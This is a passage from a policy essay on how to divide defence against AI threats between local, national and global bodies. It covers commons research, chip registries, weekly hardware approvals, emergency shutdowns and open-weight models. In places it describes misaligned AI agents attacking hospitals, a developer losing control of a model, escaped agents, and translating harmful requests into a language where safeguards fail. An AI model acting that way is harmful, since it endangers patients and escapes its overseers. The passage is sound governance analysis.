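At a 20% risk of disaster, an average of 56.6% of groups met their target with local bodies, compared with 0.05% with a global one. At a 50% risk, the figures were 97.6% and 95.3%. Local bodies helped most when players did not take the risk very seriously. Players who fear disaster enough mostly cooperate without any enforcement, so the kind of body hardly matters.

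*Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found in a related model that local schemes again outperformed global ones, and that rewarding contributors worked better than fining free riders. For hospitals, this would favor paying those that keep their software up to date over fining those that do not.

The large gap at 20% risk depends on particular assumptions in the model. The global body has to persuade 25 people to pay before it can act, while the local body needs only one. A real global body might start with money from a few rich states, as happened with smallpox eradication. The model also leaves out economies of scale for the global body, although one team of inspectors could well cost less than 25 separate teams.

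A more important assumption for AI defense is that each group of four faces its own disaster, so one group's failure doesn't harm the others. That fits a group of hospitals whose shared network could collapse without affecting hospitals elsewhere, but not the containment of dangerous AI systems, which is closer to a weakest-link good, where one failure can harm everyone. For such a threat, the share of groups that succeed is the wrong measure. If 25 groups each succeeded 97.6% of the time, independently of each other, all of them would succeed only about 54% of the time.

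The advantage of local bodies also shrinks as groups get larger, because each local body becomes more like the global one. Vasconcelos and colleagues point to the Western Climate Initiative, which began with a few American states and later added Canadian provinces and more states, including Mexican ones. They suggest reaching agreement within several small groups before attempting a larger deal, if the parties still need one. *A well-timed switch from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* (2020) also favors moving from local to global agreements at the right time. Hospitals could likewise start with regional groups and link them later, if the threat leaves enough time.

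### How polycentric systems fail

Michael McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel, who largely sympathize with polycentric governance, examine why such systems often go wrong in *When Is Polycentric Governance Sustainable?* (2020). They attribute the problems to weaknesses that tend to develop from within, including coordination failures, excessive complexity, inequality between members and a lack of clear shared goals.

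Coordination takes more work as the number of bodies grows. If each of the 18 police agencies in an average metropolitan area had to make a separate agreement with every other, they would need 153 agreements. A common set of rules or a shared meeting place reduces that number, but someone has to create and maintain it. The members of a polycentric system can easily neglect this work because no one in particular is responsible for it.

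Complexity also makes it hard to tell who is responsible. After the attack on the town hospital, the hospital, its supplier, the regional health service and the national agency could each plausibly blame another. Patients would not know whom to complain to, and voters could not easily hold anyone to account. A single agency may perform worse on average but be easier to hold responsible.

Some disputes need a third party to settle them. At Chilika Lake in India, people from outside the traditional fishing communities began to compete with them in the 1990s. There was no effective way to resolve the conflict, which turned violent, and four community members were shot in 1999. Cox and colleagues cite the case to show why a shared resource needs quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. Disputes between hospitals are unlikely to turn violent, but hospitals could still stop sharing warnings with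 a neighbor they no longer trusted.

Strong members can also take over a system without changing its formal rules. Tiffany Morrison and colleagues, in *The Black Box of Power in Polycentric Environmental Governance* (2019), distinguish the power to write the rules, the power to use discretion in carrying them out, and the power to shape how everyone understands the problem. An AI company in a national defense network might have no vote on its rules, but it could decide which warnings its software shows first. It could also persuade the other members that the main danger was foreign criminals rather than its own models.

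Critics of the commons research similarly worry that users may have a formal right to change the rules while local elites or outside officials make the real decisions. Cox and colleagues also discuss the view that Ostrom's successful communities worked because their members were vulnerable to one another. A farmer who took too much water one year might need a neighbor's help the next. A large company that could easily leave the network would not be vulnerable in this way, so the other members would have less influence over it.

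Formal independence can also survive after a system has stopped working well. In an earlier study of how Australia governs the Great Barrier Reef, Morrison found that a stable structure with many bodies at several levels had developed by 2011, but that political and economic pressures had begun to change its effectiveness from about 2005. Checking only whether the bodies still existed would not have revealed this change.

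### An opponent that looks for gaps

Research on commons is mostly about relations among the users of a resource, such as a fishery, that does not plan against them, so it applies best to relations among defenders. A hospital that skips security updates is like a farmer who takes too much water, because it gains a little and exposes everyone else. The organizations that share its network could appoint a monitor who answers to all of them. They could warn the hospital after a first lapse, limit its network access after a second, and disconnect it if it still did not install the updates.

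The same penalties would do little to an attacker. The communities in Ostrom's cases could punish rule-breakers because they knew the offenders and would meet them again. A criminal in another country can stay anonymous, and a misaligned AI agent may not respond to a fine or a warning. Nearly all the successful communities also had clear rules about who belonged, which are harder to enforce when an intruder can log in with a stolen password.

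A gap in a defense matters more when attackers can search for it. Suppose a fishing community watches 19 of its 20 coves. It can see 95% of the poaching if poachers choose coves at random, but none if they can check every cove first, because they will all go to the unwatched one. Real poachers do some of this checking, but a group of AI agents could test every hospital in a country for weaknesses at once. Most of the police and commons research measures average performance, so it may make a dispersed defense look safer than it is.

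An intelligent opponent can also interfere with cooperation itself. Ostrom reports that people in laboratory experiments took less from a shared resource when they were allowed to talk. They could assume that everyone in the conversation was a real participant. In a network of hospitals that share warnings, an attacker may read the warnings or send a false one that persuades members to shut down healthy machines. The network therefore needs some form of identity check before open communication can help. The villages in these studies rarely needed one because their members knew each other.

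Overlap between defenders might close some of these gaps, but the police agencies in the 80 metropolitan areas overlapped too little to show whether a second agency would notice what the first missed.

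## Which functions against AI threats need global scale?

Policing in American cities was most efficient when many local forces patrolled the streets and a few crime laboratories served them all. Defense against AI threats also requires assigning each function to a suitable scale, but some functions concern every country at once, and no government has authority over all countries.

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, examined nine areas of AI policy and looked for four factors that give states a reason to act together:

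- Harm or benefit crosses borders.
- Companies can move to wherever the rules are loosest, which is known as regulatory arbitrage.
- Some states lack the skills and staff to govern AI themselves.
- National rules have to be compatible, or interoperable, to work well.

They found strong benefits from international action in five areas: oversight of companies that rent out computing power, model evaluation, incident monitoring, risk management procedures, and content provenance (recording whether AI produced an image or text). The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, bias, and chip distribution. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the partner institutes, recommends national rules or lighter international arrangements for those four.

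The factors suggest why the high-scoring areas did well. A model that can write malware in one country can write it in any other, few states have the experts to test for this, and if states tested separately, a developer could choose the most lenient one. Incident reports help other countries only if everyone describes incidents in compatible terms. For computing power, suppose a developer must report any training run on more than 10,000 chips, and it rents 4,000 for one run from each of three providers in different countries. Each provider would see a run well below the threshold, and they would discover the total of 12,000 only by comparing records.

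International action also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists lost sovereignty, fewer regulatory experiments and long negotiations between countries with different priorities. So a function should not move to the global level just because it has some effect abroad.

### Why chips scored low

The result for chips is surprising, because many proposals for global control start with them. Inspectors can count chips, while data and program code are easy to copy and hide. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, presents a report by nineteen experts who consider computing power unlike any other input to AI in this respect. Their options include a global registry of chips bound for AI supercomputers, a built-in limit on how many other chips each chip can connect to, and a "start switch" for training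 that several parties hold jointly so that they can veto a risky run (Bennett School, 2024).

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers arrangements modeled on nuclear control, including an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These arrangements would aim to assure governments that nobody is carrying out a secret or unsafe frontier training run.

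These proposals are compatible with the low score. Dennis and colleagues asked how much states gain by handling an area internationally, and a control can be valuable without many participants. A few companies in a few countries make the most advanced chips, so those countries can restrict sales without anyone else's agreement. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) describes how the United States has done this to hinder China's AI development. A Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council in 2023 that the restrictions undermined the prospects for cooperation. A global agreement on chip sales would require either the sellers to give up an advantage over their rivals or the rivals to accept a disadvantage.

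Tracking every chip is also difficult. If 1% of the chips in a ten-million-chip registry went missing, those 100,000 chips would be enough for a very large training run. Data centers are easier to watch, because a large run brings thousands of chips together in buildings that use a lot of electricity. A registry could still help inspectors decide where to look.

### Ten functions compared

All nine areas concern the governance of AI itself, so they leave out much of the work of defending a hospital. The table adds three considerations that the four factors omit: how fast somebody has to act, how separate efforts combine, and how much damage the responsible body could do by abusing its position. The ratings are rough judgments because nobody has measured most of these quantities.

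| Function | Spillover | Savings of scale | Local variation | How efforts combine | Time to act | Danger if abused | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the most dangerous systems | High | Medium | Low | Weakest link | Months | High | All capable states jointly; each enforces at home |
| Oversight of large training runs | High | Medium | Low | Weakest link | Days | High | The host state, with foreign inspection |
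| Security of model weights | High | Medium | Low | Weakest link | Minutes | Medium | The developer, under an international minimum |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | High | High | Low | Best shot | Weeks | Medium | A few institutes that share results |
| Testing in local languages and settings | Mixed | Low | High | Sum | Weeks | Low | National or regional institutes |
| DNA-synthesis screening | High | High | Low | Weakest link | Days | Medium | Suppliers, under an international minimum |
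| Finding and fixing software flaws | High | High | Low | Best shot | Hours to days | High | Many teams, with pooled funding |
| Hardening hospitals, water and power | Mixed | Medium | High | Weakest link within a network | Days to months | High | The operator, with national standards and aid |
| Switching off a compromised system | High | Low | High | Weakest link | Minutes | High | Whoever runs the machine |
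| Recovery | Medium | Medium | High | Sum | Hours to weeks | Medium | The operator, with a shared reserve |

Limits are the only function that clearly needs a joint decision by states. Several other functions need a common minimum or a shared channel, but companies, national institutes or hospitals can keep doing the work.

### Limits and the inspections behind them

A limit might ban the release of any model that reliably helps with biological weapons. If one country with the necessary chips and engineers allows such a model, developers can move there and people everywhere face the danger. Towns and regions have no special needs that would justify different rules.

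A global limit could start with a few major powers. Roberts and colleagues observe that the capacity to develop and regulate AI is highly concentrated, so an agreement between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. They leave aside whether other countries would see the agreement as legitimate. The three parties would have to admit new members as the ability to build dangerous systems spread.

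A body that decides who may build powerful AI could use that power to protect favored companies or countries. One safeguard is to have it check national regulators and let those regulators supervise the companies. Civil aviation works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how states supervise their airlines, and the United States restricts airlines from countries whose supervision falls short.

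Limits mean little unless someone can detect violations. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future include how much computing power a developer has, whether it is training models or running finished ones, where the computers are, and whether the developer follows its safety procedures. The host state is best placed to do most of this, because it can enter the building and order the electricity cut off. But a rival state will not trust the host's word about its own companies, so some inspectors have to come from abroad. They can limit the damage to privacy and trade secrets by recording how many chips a customer used and for how long, without looking at the customer's data.

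A jointly held start switch would be stronger but riskier than inspection. If five states each held a key and a large training run needed all five keys, any one state could block a rival's harmless model. If three keys were enough, three allies could approve their own dangerous run and block the other two states' safe ones.

### Model weights and DNA orders

Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy. The developer controls the machines that store the weights and has to protect them, but it bears only part of the harm from a theft, so it needs to meet an international minimum standard, with outside checks. Giving a global agency its own copies for safekeeping would increase the risk of theft, because each copy is another target.

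Other governments would need to hear about a theft quickly. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria for deciding when to escalate an incident internationally. It proposes escalating a few kinds of incident immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm. These include stolen weights, a developer's loss of control over a model, and AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

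DNA-synthesis screening guards against one way of turning such assistance into a weapon. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. A careful supplier checks the customer's identity and compares each order with sequences from dangerous viruses and bacteria. A malicious customer will look for a supplier that skips these checks, or might split an order among several suppliers so that none sees enough of it to become suspicious. Suppliers therefore need a common minimum standard and a confidential way to compare suspicious orders, but no global agency has to read every order.

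Screening is also partly a best-shot problem, because a few expert groups can maintain the reference list and the software for everyone. Their work matters more if AI helps malicious customers get around older lists. Small suppliers may need these tools for free, since they are the most likely to skip screening to save money.

### One test for the world, and many local ones

A single global institute that tests for dangerous capabilities would be cheapest, but nobody would catch its mistakes. If each institute has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability, and their errors are independent, two institutes would both miss it 4% of the time, three would all miss it 0.8% of the time, and four would all miss it 0.16% of the time. Three or four institutes would therefore provide most of the benefit, as long as they use different methods.

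Detecting a danger is a best-shot good, but preventing the harm is not. If three institutes warn about a model and one country still lets the developer release it, the warning alone does not protect other countries.

Local tests address different questions, such as whether an AI system suits a particular clinic, which is mostly a concern for that clinic's country. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) gives the example of a researcher in Nairobi who notices risks involving language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses. An institution in New Delhi may also understand conditions of use that a European laboratory cannot see.

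But a model's safeguards may also fail in one language while working in others. An attacker anywhere can then translate a harmful request into that language. Because such a failure is a global problem, the local institute that discovers it needs a direct way to report it to the developer and to the institutes testing for dangerous capabilities. This is why the table lists the spillover as mixed.

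### Flaws, fixes and essential services

Pooled global funding is well suited to finding software flaws and developing fixes, but the managers of a distant fund cannot know when a hospital can safely restart the computer that monitors patients during surgery.

One global agency should not collect all the flaws either. Unfixed flaws can be used in attacks, so a central store of them would attract thieves and governments that want to spy on each other. Finders can instead report each flaw to the supplier that can fix it, and tell others once a fix exists. Several teams may then find the same flaw without knowing that others have found it. That duplication costs money, but it also makes it harder for any one organization to keep a flaw secret for its own use.

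Hospitals, water and power need protection at different scales. A town's water plant often serves only that town, so its failure does little direct harm elsewhere. Electricity grids cross borders. In November 2006, a German company switched off a power line over the river Ems, and homes as far away as Spain lost electricity. Grid operators therefore need binding rules that cover the whole connected grid, which may be larger than a country but is much smaller than the world. Hospitals fall between the two, depending on how much of their network they share.

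Central staff who took over a site's controls would know less about the site than the people who run it, and would gain the power to turn off a city's water. A national authority can set minimum standards and pay for help without access to those controls.

Recovery also depends on local staff, who know which records doctors need first. But some equipment is too expensive for every town to keep in reserve. A large power transformer can take more than a year to replace, so a region or country has good reason to store spares. A global store would be less useful because such heavy equipment is slow to transport and grids use different designs.

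### Who should be able to switch a system off?

When the town hospital comes under attack, several organizations can help stop it. The hospital can disconnect its own server, and the company that rents out the attacking computers can shut them down. If the agents use a model that runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can block the account. Each can act within minutes on equipment it already controls, whereas a global agency would first have to find out whose equipment it was.

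The hospital cannot shut down computers in another country, and a police request may take weeks. Governments could agree in advance to require large computing providers to keep staff on duty around the clock and answer a verified emergency request within, say, an hour. The provider would decide whether to shut the computers down, and its own government could overrule it, so the agreement would not require an international body with the power to shut computers down.

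A central switch for disconnecting systems would be faster in some attacks, but its holder could also use it to silence a political opponent or paralyze a rival's economy, as could an attacker who stole the access codes. If only one alarm in twenty is real, automatic disconnection would also interrupt nineteen healthy systems for each compromised one. Local staff can judge whether a ten-minute interruption is acceptable, as it may be for an office but not for an operating room.

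Starting and stopping a dangerous system also call for different rules. Requiring several approvals before a risky training run is sensible, because waiting does little damage. Any one of several authorized people should be able to order an emergency stop alone, because waiting for the others could be disastrous. Someone else should then quickly review the stop, so that nobody can make a temporary power permanent.

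### Models that anyone can download

Much of this scheme relies on chokepoints, meaning the few developers, data centers and chip makers that most frontier AI depends on. Open-weight models weaken the scheme because their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. No company can then block an account or withdraw the model, and users can train away its safeguards.

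A model with 100 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 50 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. If an attacker runs it on a machine at home, no computing provider has a record of it, and an inspector of large data centers would not find it.

Chokepoints still limit the scale of such an attack. If a powerful workstation can run five agents at once, an attacker who wants a thousand needs 200 workstations, which are expensive to buy and hard to hide. Renting that capacity would again involve a provider that might notice. But attackers can also use stolen accounts or take over other people's computers, so provider oversight makes large attacks harder without ruling them out.

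The best opportunity for control comes before the developer publishes the weights. Training a frontier model requires many chips, whether or not the developer later publishes it. A government can test the model before publication and forbid its release if the danger is serious enough. If one country mistakenly allows publication, the model becomes available everywhere, so publishing the most dangerous models is a strong candidate for a global limit.

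Even this control weakens with time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 81,000 chips to train today would take 27,000 next year, 9,000 the year after and 1,000 after four years. Inspectors who watch only training runs above 10,000 chips would miss it within two years. They could lower the threshold, but would then have to watch many more companies, most of them harmless. Limits on training therefore mainly provide time to put other defenses in place, such as fixing security flaws and screening DNA orders, which work regardless of where a model runs.

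There is also a good case for allowing open-weight models that aren't seriously dangerous. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to an outside company, and can keep using it if the developer closes or raises its prices. Local institutes can test these models without asking for access. A ban on all open-weight models would take these advantages away from local defenders and make them more dependent on a few suppliers.

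### One institution or many?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew on the history of trade and environmental treaties. They concluded that a single body has more political influence than several separate ones and costs less to take part in, since a small state or charity can send experts to one organization more easily than to ten. A single body can also prevent contradictory rules. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged substitute chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this conflict with climate policy.

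Large organizations, however, are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the negotiations that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues also warn that a company can lobby one organization more cheaply than many, and that a central organization may fail to adapt when the problem changes. An ineffective one may then block better efforts. Having many institutions does not guarantee independence either, because powerful states and companies can afford to send people to every meeting.

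They also describe a choice between broad membership and strict rules, since strict rules tend to discourage states from joining. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change weakened its obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. This choice is especially hard for limits on AI. An agreement without the leading AI states would leave out the companies that matter most, but one that those states accept easily might not restrain their companies.

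Cihon and colleagues' strongest conclusion is that a well-designed body for a coherent set of problems could help, but a bad one that governments cannot get rid of might be worse than fragmentation. They suggest monitoring whether existing institutions contradict each other, coordinate or fill gaps. That advice suits functions such as testing, where governments can start with a network and centralize later. It is riskier for limits on dangerous systems, because a single failure could be irreversible.

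Roberts and colleagues more clearly oppose a new central body. They prefer to strengthen the existing network of institutions through common goals, better information sharing and ways to resolve conflicts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an economic policy organization of mostly wealthy countries, could provide expert guidance in the meantime. They cite climate policy as a precedent, since it turned toward action by local governments and companies after the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009.

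Roberts and colleagues reject an "IAEA for AI" partly because AI is a loose collection of problems and lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear material. This is a good argument against one agency for everything from facial recognition to autonomous weapons, but it is less persuasive against an agency that only inspects large training runs, which depend on scarce chips. Their historical objection is stronger. The IAEA began in 1957 but gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and governments at the time agreed that nuclear weapons threatened human survival. Roberts and colleagues saw no such agreement about AI.

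Voluntary cooperation has a poor record too. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organization, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter worked with UNESCO to put the proposed policy tools into practice. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate efforts to make AI rules compatible, and governance will probably remain a network.

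### The Finnish–Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint statement, reproduced in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The statement's 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. According to Komaitis, the coalition had grown to more than 30 countries by mid-October.

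The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make expertise available in all regions. They also ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution, which could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

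The institution is so far only an idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the statement is not binding and does not define the capability levels. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA. Stubb also favored that model, within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the plan just because of the UN's involvement.

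Komaitis supports the testing, common standards and incident reports but has doubts about the institution. He worries that governments depend on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies, and he wants to build independent expertise in many countries first. His model is the Internet, where separate organizations develop technical standards, allocate addresses within regions and coordinate names, and none of them runs the whole network. For AI, he proposes connecting national testing institutes through common methods, accreditation and secure access to models.

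The Internet is a good precedent for sharing tests and warnings. It also relies on a single global coordinator for some functions, such as naming, because two organizations could otherwise assign the same name to different websites. It is therefore better evidence for deciding separately who should perform each function than for avoiding global bodies altogether.

Internet standards are a weaker precedent for limits on AI. A network operator that ignores Internet standards mostly cuts itself off from everyone else, so it has its own reasons to comply. An AI developer that ignores a safety limit might gain an advantage over its competitors. Better-informed national institutes would notice the violation, but they could not stop a developer in another country. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the Internet. This concentration makes independent expertise more urgent,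 but it also means that an agreement on limits would have to restrain relatively few companies.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organization in Berlin, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He wants the European Union and the United States to act against the leading companies now under existing laws on AI and computer attacks. Such enforcement would not restrain developers outside their reach, but it could begin without a treaty and would not prevent one.

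### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The two leading AI powers have started with a smaller task. At the end of their summit in September 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The main difference is that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that neither government had yet specified when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information they would exchange.

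The channel's usefulness will depend on which incidents it covers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent's unauthorized access to computers in either country could be enough. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings, but also more of them, so officials might start to ignore them. Neither threshold would clearly cover the theft of model weights, which may cause no visible harm until someone uses them.

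Triolo also explains that each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, officials in Washington might learn about an escaped agent from the news and have nothing to tell Beijing. Governments would also need technical staff to judge the reports, and rules to protect sensitive information. A country that reports stolen model weights reveals that its security failed, and may reveal what the model can do.

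On 11 November 2026, Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that work on the US-China AI dialogue had begun. It also reported that he expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The next day, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the alert channel as still under development. Even once it works, it will connect only two governments, so a hospital in a third country would get a warning only if one of them passed it on.

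## Can nested authorities gain economies of scale without pooling power?

Finding software flaws, testing models and watching networks for intruders all cost less when done on a large scale, but if one organization does this work for everyone, it may be able to withhold it from any of them. Nested authorities can try to get the savings without giving one organization that power. They can buy a service but keep control of decisions about it, agree on technical standards, lend each other staff, or set up a separate body for a single task. For powers too dangerous for one body to hold alone, they can require several independent bodies to approve each use.

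### Forty-two cities and one sheriff

Under the Lakewood Plan, cities buy policing from Los Angeles County, which separates the provision of the service from its production. The county sheriff hires, trains and equips the officers, so a small city can have detectives and a crime laboratory it could not afford alone.

Money played a large part in the plan's origins. According to the newsletter *Sheriffs for hire*, a utility company paid for much of the campaign to make Lakewood a city because it wanted to keep the residents as customers, and the county saw a chance to earn money. Other cities soon followed, and the county had 26 contract cities by 1960. A bulletin from the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department (2019) counts 42 contract cities among the county's 88. The Los Angeles Times' *Looking for a Bargain in Policing* puts the contract cities' total population at nearly 1.6 million.

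The councils can choose how much to buy, but their contracts have made the Sheriff's Department much bigger. The City of Lakewood's *Chapter 9*, part of a local history, credits the plan with turning the department into the largest local police force in the country. The department offers every city much the same terms. Its *Municipal Law Enforcement Services Agreements*, a letter from the sheriff to the Los Angeles County board, sought approval for one standard agreement with all 42 cities, running from July 2024 to June 2029.

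That agreement did not settle an old dispute over how the county and the city should divide the cost when a deputy injures someone and the victim sues. WEHOonline's *WeHo prepares to renew contract with LASD* (2024) reports that the cities pay much of this cost through a shared liability fund, and that negotiators had not resolved the dispute by the renewal deadline. A hospital that buys network monitoring would need to settle in advance who pays for the supplier's mistakes, because one could shut down its emergency room.

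Buyers also have to check what they receive. Compton disbanded its police department in 2000 and hired the sheriff's department. In a *Complaint For Damages* (2021), the city accused the sheriff's department of "minutes fraud", or charging for patrol time it had not delivered. This is an allegation in a lawsuit, but any city without its own police officers would find such a bill hard to check. Likewise, a hospital needs at least one employee who can stage a harmless intrusion and see whether the monitoring company notices.

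A dissatisfied city can end its contract, though it may soon return. Hawaiian Gardens and Cudahy both left and came back a few years later. Maywood had its own police until its insurer canceled the city's liability coverage. *L.A. County Sheriff's Department takes over town's policing*, in American City & County, recounts how the sheriff took over almost overnight. Maywood was lucky to have a large producer of police services nearby, but a city that needs police immediately has little bargaining power.

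### The price of a second supplier

Leaving is easier if there is somebody else to buy from, and a second supplier need not waste much of the savings. Suppose a monitoring center costs $2 million a year to run, plus $50,000 for each hospital it watches. A hospital with its own center pays $2,050,000. The annual bill is much lower if forty hospitals share:

| Centers serving the forty hospitals | Cost per hospital | Share of the possible saving |
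|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | 100% |
| 2 | $150,000 | 97% |
| 4 | $250,000 | 92% |

Each hospital may still prefer the single center. A supplier that can lose business has to treat all its customers better, so the extra $50,000 benefits every customer, and each hospital would like the others to pay for the rival. A regional health authority could solve this with a matching grant or by splitting the contract between two companies from the start.

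The calculation changes if the fixed cost is very large. At $200 million a year, a second center would raise each hospital's bill from about $5 million to about $10 million. Frontier models are much closer to this case, although their developers can spread the cost over far more customers.

### Standards and borrowed staff

In February 1904, a fire destroyed more than 1,500 buildings in central Baltimore. Crews from Washington, Philadelphia and other cities brought plenty of equipment, but many could not connect their hoses to Baltimore's hydrants. The cities used couplings of different sizes and had never agreed on a standard screw thread.

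Shared technical standards let separate organizations combine their work without a central authority. If hospitals log their network traffic in the same format, technicians from one hospital can read another's logs during an attack. A hospital can also change monitoring companies without converting years of data, so a standard can make customers less dependent on a supplier.

However, whoever writes the standard gains some power. A large company may push for a format that only its own products handle well. A standard can also spread a mistake if everyone uses the same software to meet it. It is safer to standardize the connections between systems and let each hospital choose its own systems.

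Mutual aid needs an agreement about command and money as well as matching equipment. American states use the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996. The state that asks for help directs the visiting teams' work, pays their costs and generally takes on liability for their mistakes. The teams then go home, so a state can borrow a large force without creating a permanent one. But mutual aid, like the EU's pool of response teams, cannot cope with an attack on every member at once.

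### One body for each task

In *The New Democratic Federalism for Europe* (1999), the economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger proposed "functional, overlapping and competing jurisdictions". Each jurisdiction would perform one function, or a few related ones, over whatever territory suited that work. Communities, and sometimes individual citizens, could choose which jurisdictions to join. Members would control them through elections and referendums, and each jurisdiction could raise its own taxes. Switzerland already has something similar in its school communes, which in some cantons have different borders from the towns.

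Under such a scheme, the town hospital might belong to a regional body for network monitoring, a national one for emergency staff and an international one for warnings about software flaws. If the hospital quarreled with the monitoring body, it would still receive warnings and emergency staff. A single agency in charge of all three services could threaten to withhold them all.

One drawback is that people have more bodies to watch. If a town has six, voters have six budgets to read and six boards to elect, and most will probably ignore them. A software supplier with a strong interest in one board could then take it over without much resistance. A body responsible only for security also has little reason to consider whether a disconnected hospital can still treat patients.

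Collective defense also limits the right to leave. When a network is only as secure as its weakest member, a hospital that quits the monitoring body to save money endangers everyone who stays. Members could be allowed to switch monitoring bodies but required to belong to one.

### Three signatures a week

Some powers are hard to divide by territory or task because they are meant to affect everyone at once. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes one such power in *d/acc*, although most of the essay argues for dispersing defense. The term "d/acc" stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin wants people to develop protective technologies faster, such as air filters, vaccines with openly published instructions and secure software, and to design them to work without a trusted authority in charge.

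His main argument is that free and decentralized societies do best when defense is easy. When attack is easy, people face repeated disasters, or somebody offers to protect them and then stays in power permanently. He adds that the center is often a source of danger itself. His examples include the World Health Organization taking years to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air, and the disputed possibility that government-funded virus research started the pandemic.

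Critics concerned with AI safety replied that there may be only a few years to build these defenses. Buterin found this the most convincing objection to his earlier writing, and he considers two ways to gain time. The milder one is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over. If attacking agents used the hospital's server to damage the laboratory, the hospital would have to pay. Every owner would then have a reason to improve security without any central inspector, but a poor clinic might be unable to pay for either the security or the damage.

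If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it run only if three major international bodies all sign an approval every week. At least one of the three would have to be independent of any military. Consumer devices would be exempt. Each signature would apply to all industrial AI hardware worldwide, so the signers could not switch off a rival's computers while keeping their own country's running.

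Because all three bodies must sign, any one can cause a pause by refusing. Suppose, for example, that the three decide independently, and that each would refuse 5% of the time in a false alarm and 80% of the time in a real emergency.

| Signatures needed to keep running | Chance that a false alarm causes a pause | Chance that a real emergency causes none |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 10% |
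| 1 of 3 | 0.01% | 49% |

Under Buterin's rule, the bodies would rarely miss an emergency, but each would have great bargaining power. A body that cares little about AI could threaten a pause to win concessions on something else. The pause would also hurt that body's friends, which makes the threat less attractive but does not remove it. The numbers also depend on the bodies judging independently. If all three relied on the same intelligence report, they would tend to make the same mistake.

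The pause could also take a week to start, because hardware would keep running until its last approval expired. It would cut hospitals off from any defensive AI that runs in large data centers, just when they might need it. Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, because in five years a laptop can probably do what only a supercomputer can do today.

### From the Morris worm to FIRST

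Cyber defenders have been sharing work across borders since the early Internet. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that exploited flaws in certain Unix computers. By a common estimate, it infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the Internet at the time. A friend of Morris's anonymously sent instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Programmers at several universities eventually worked out fixes, largely by calling on people they already knew.

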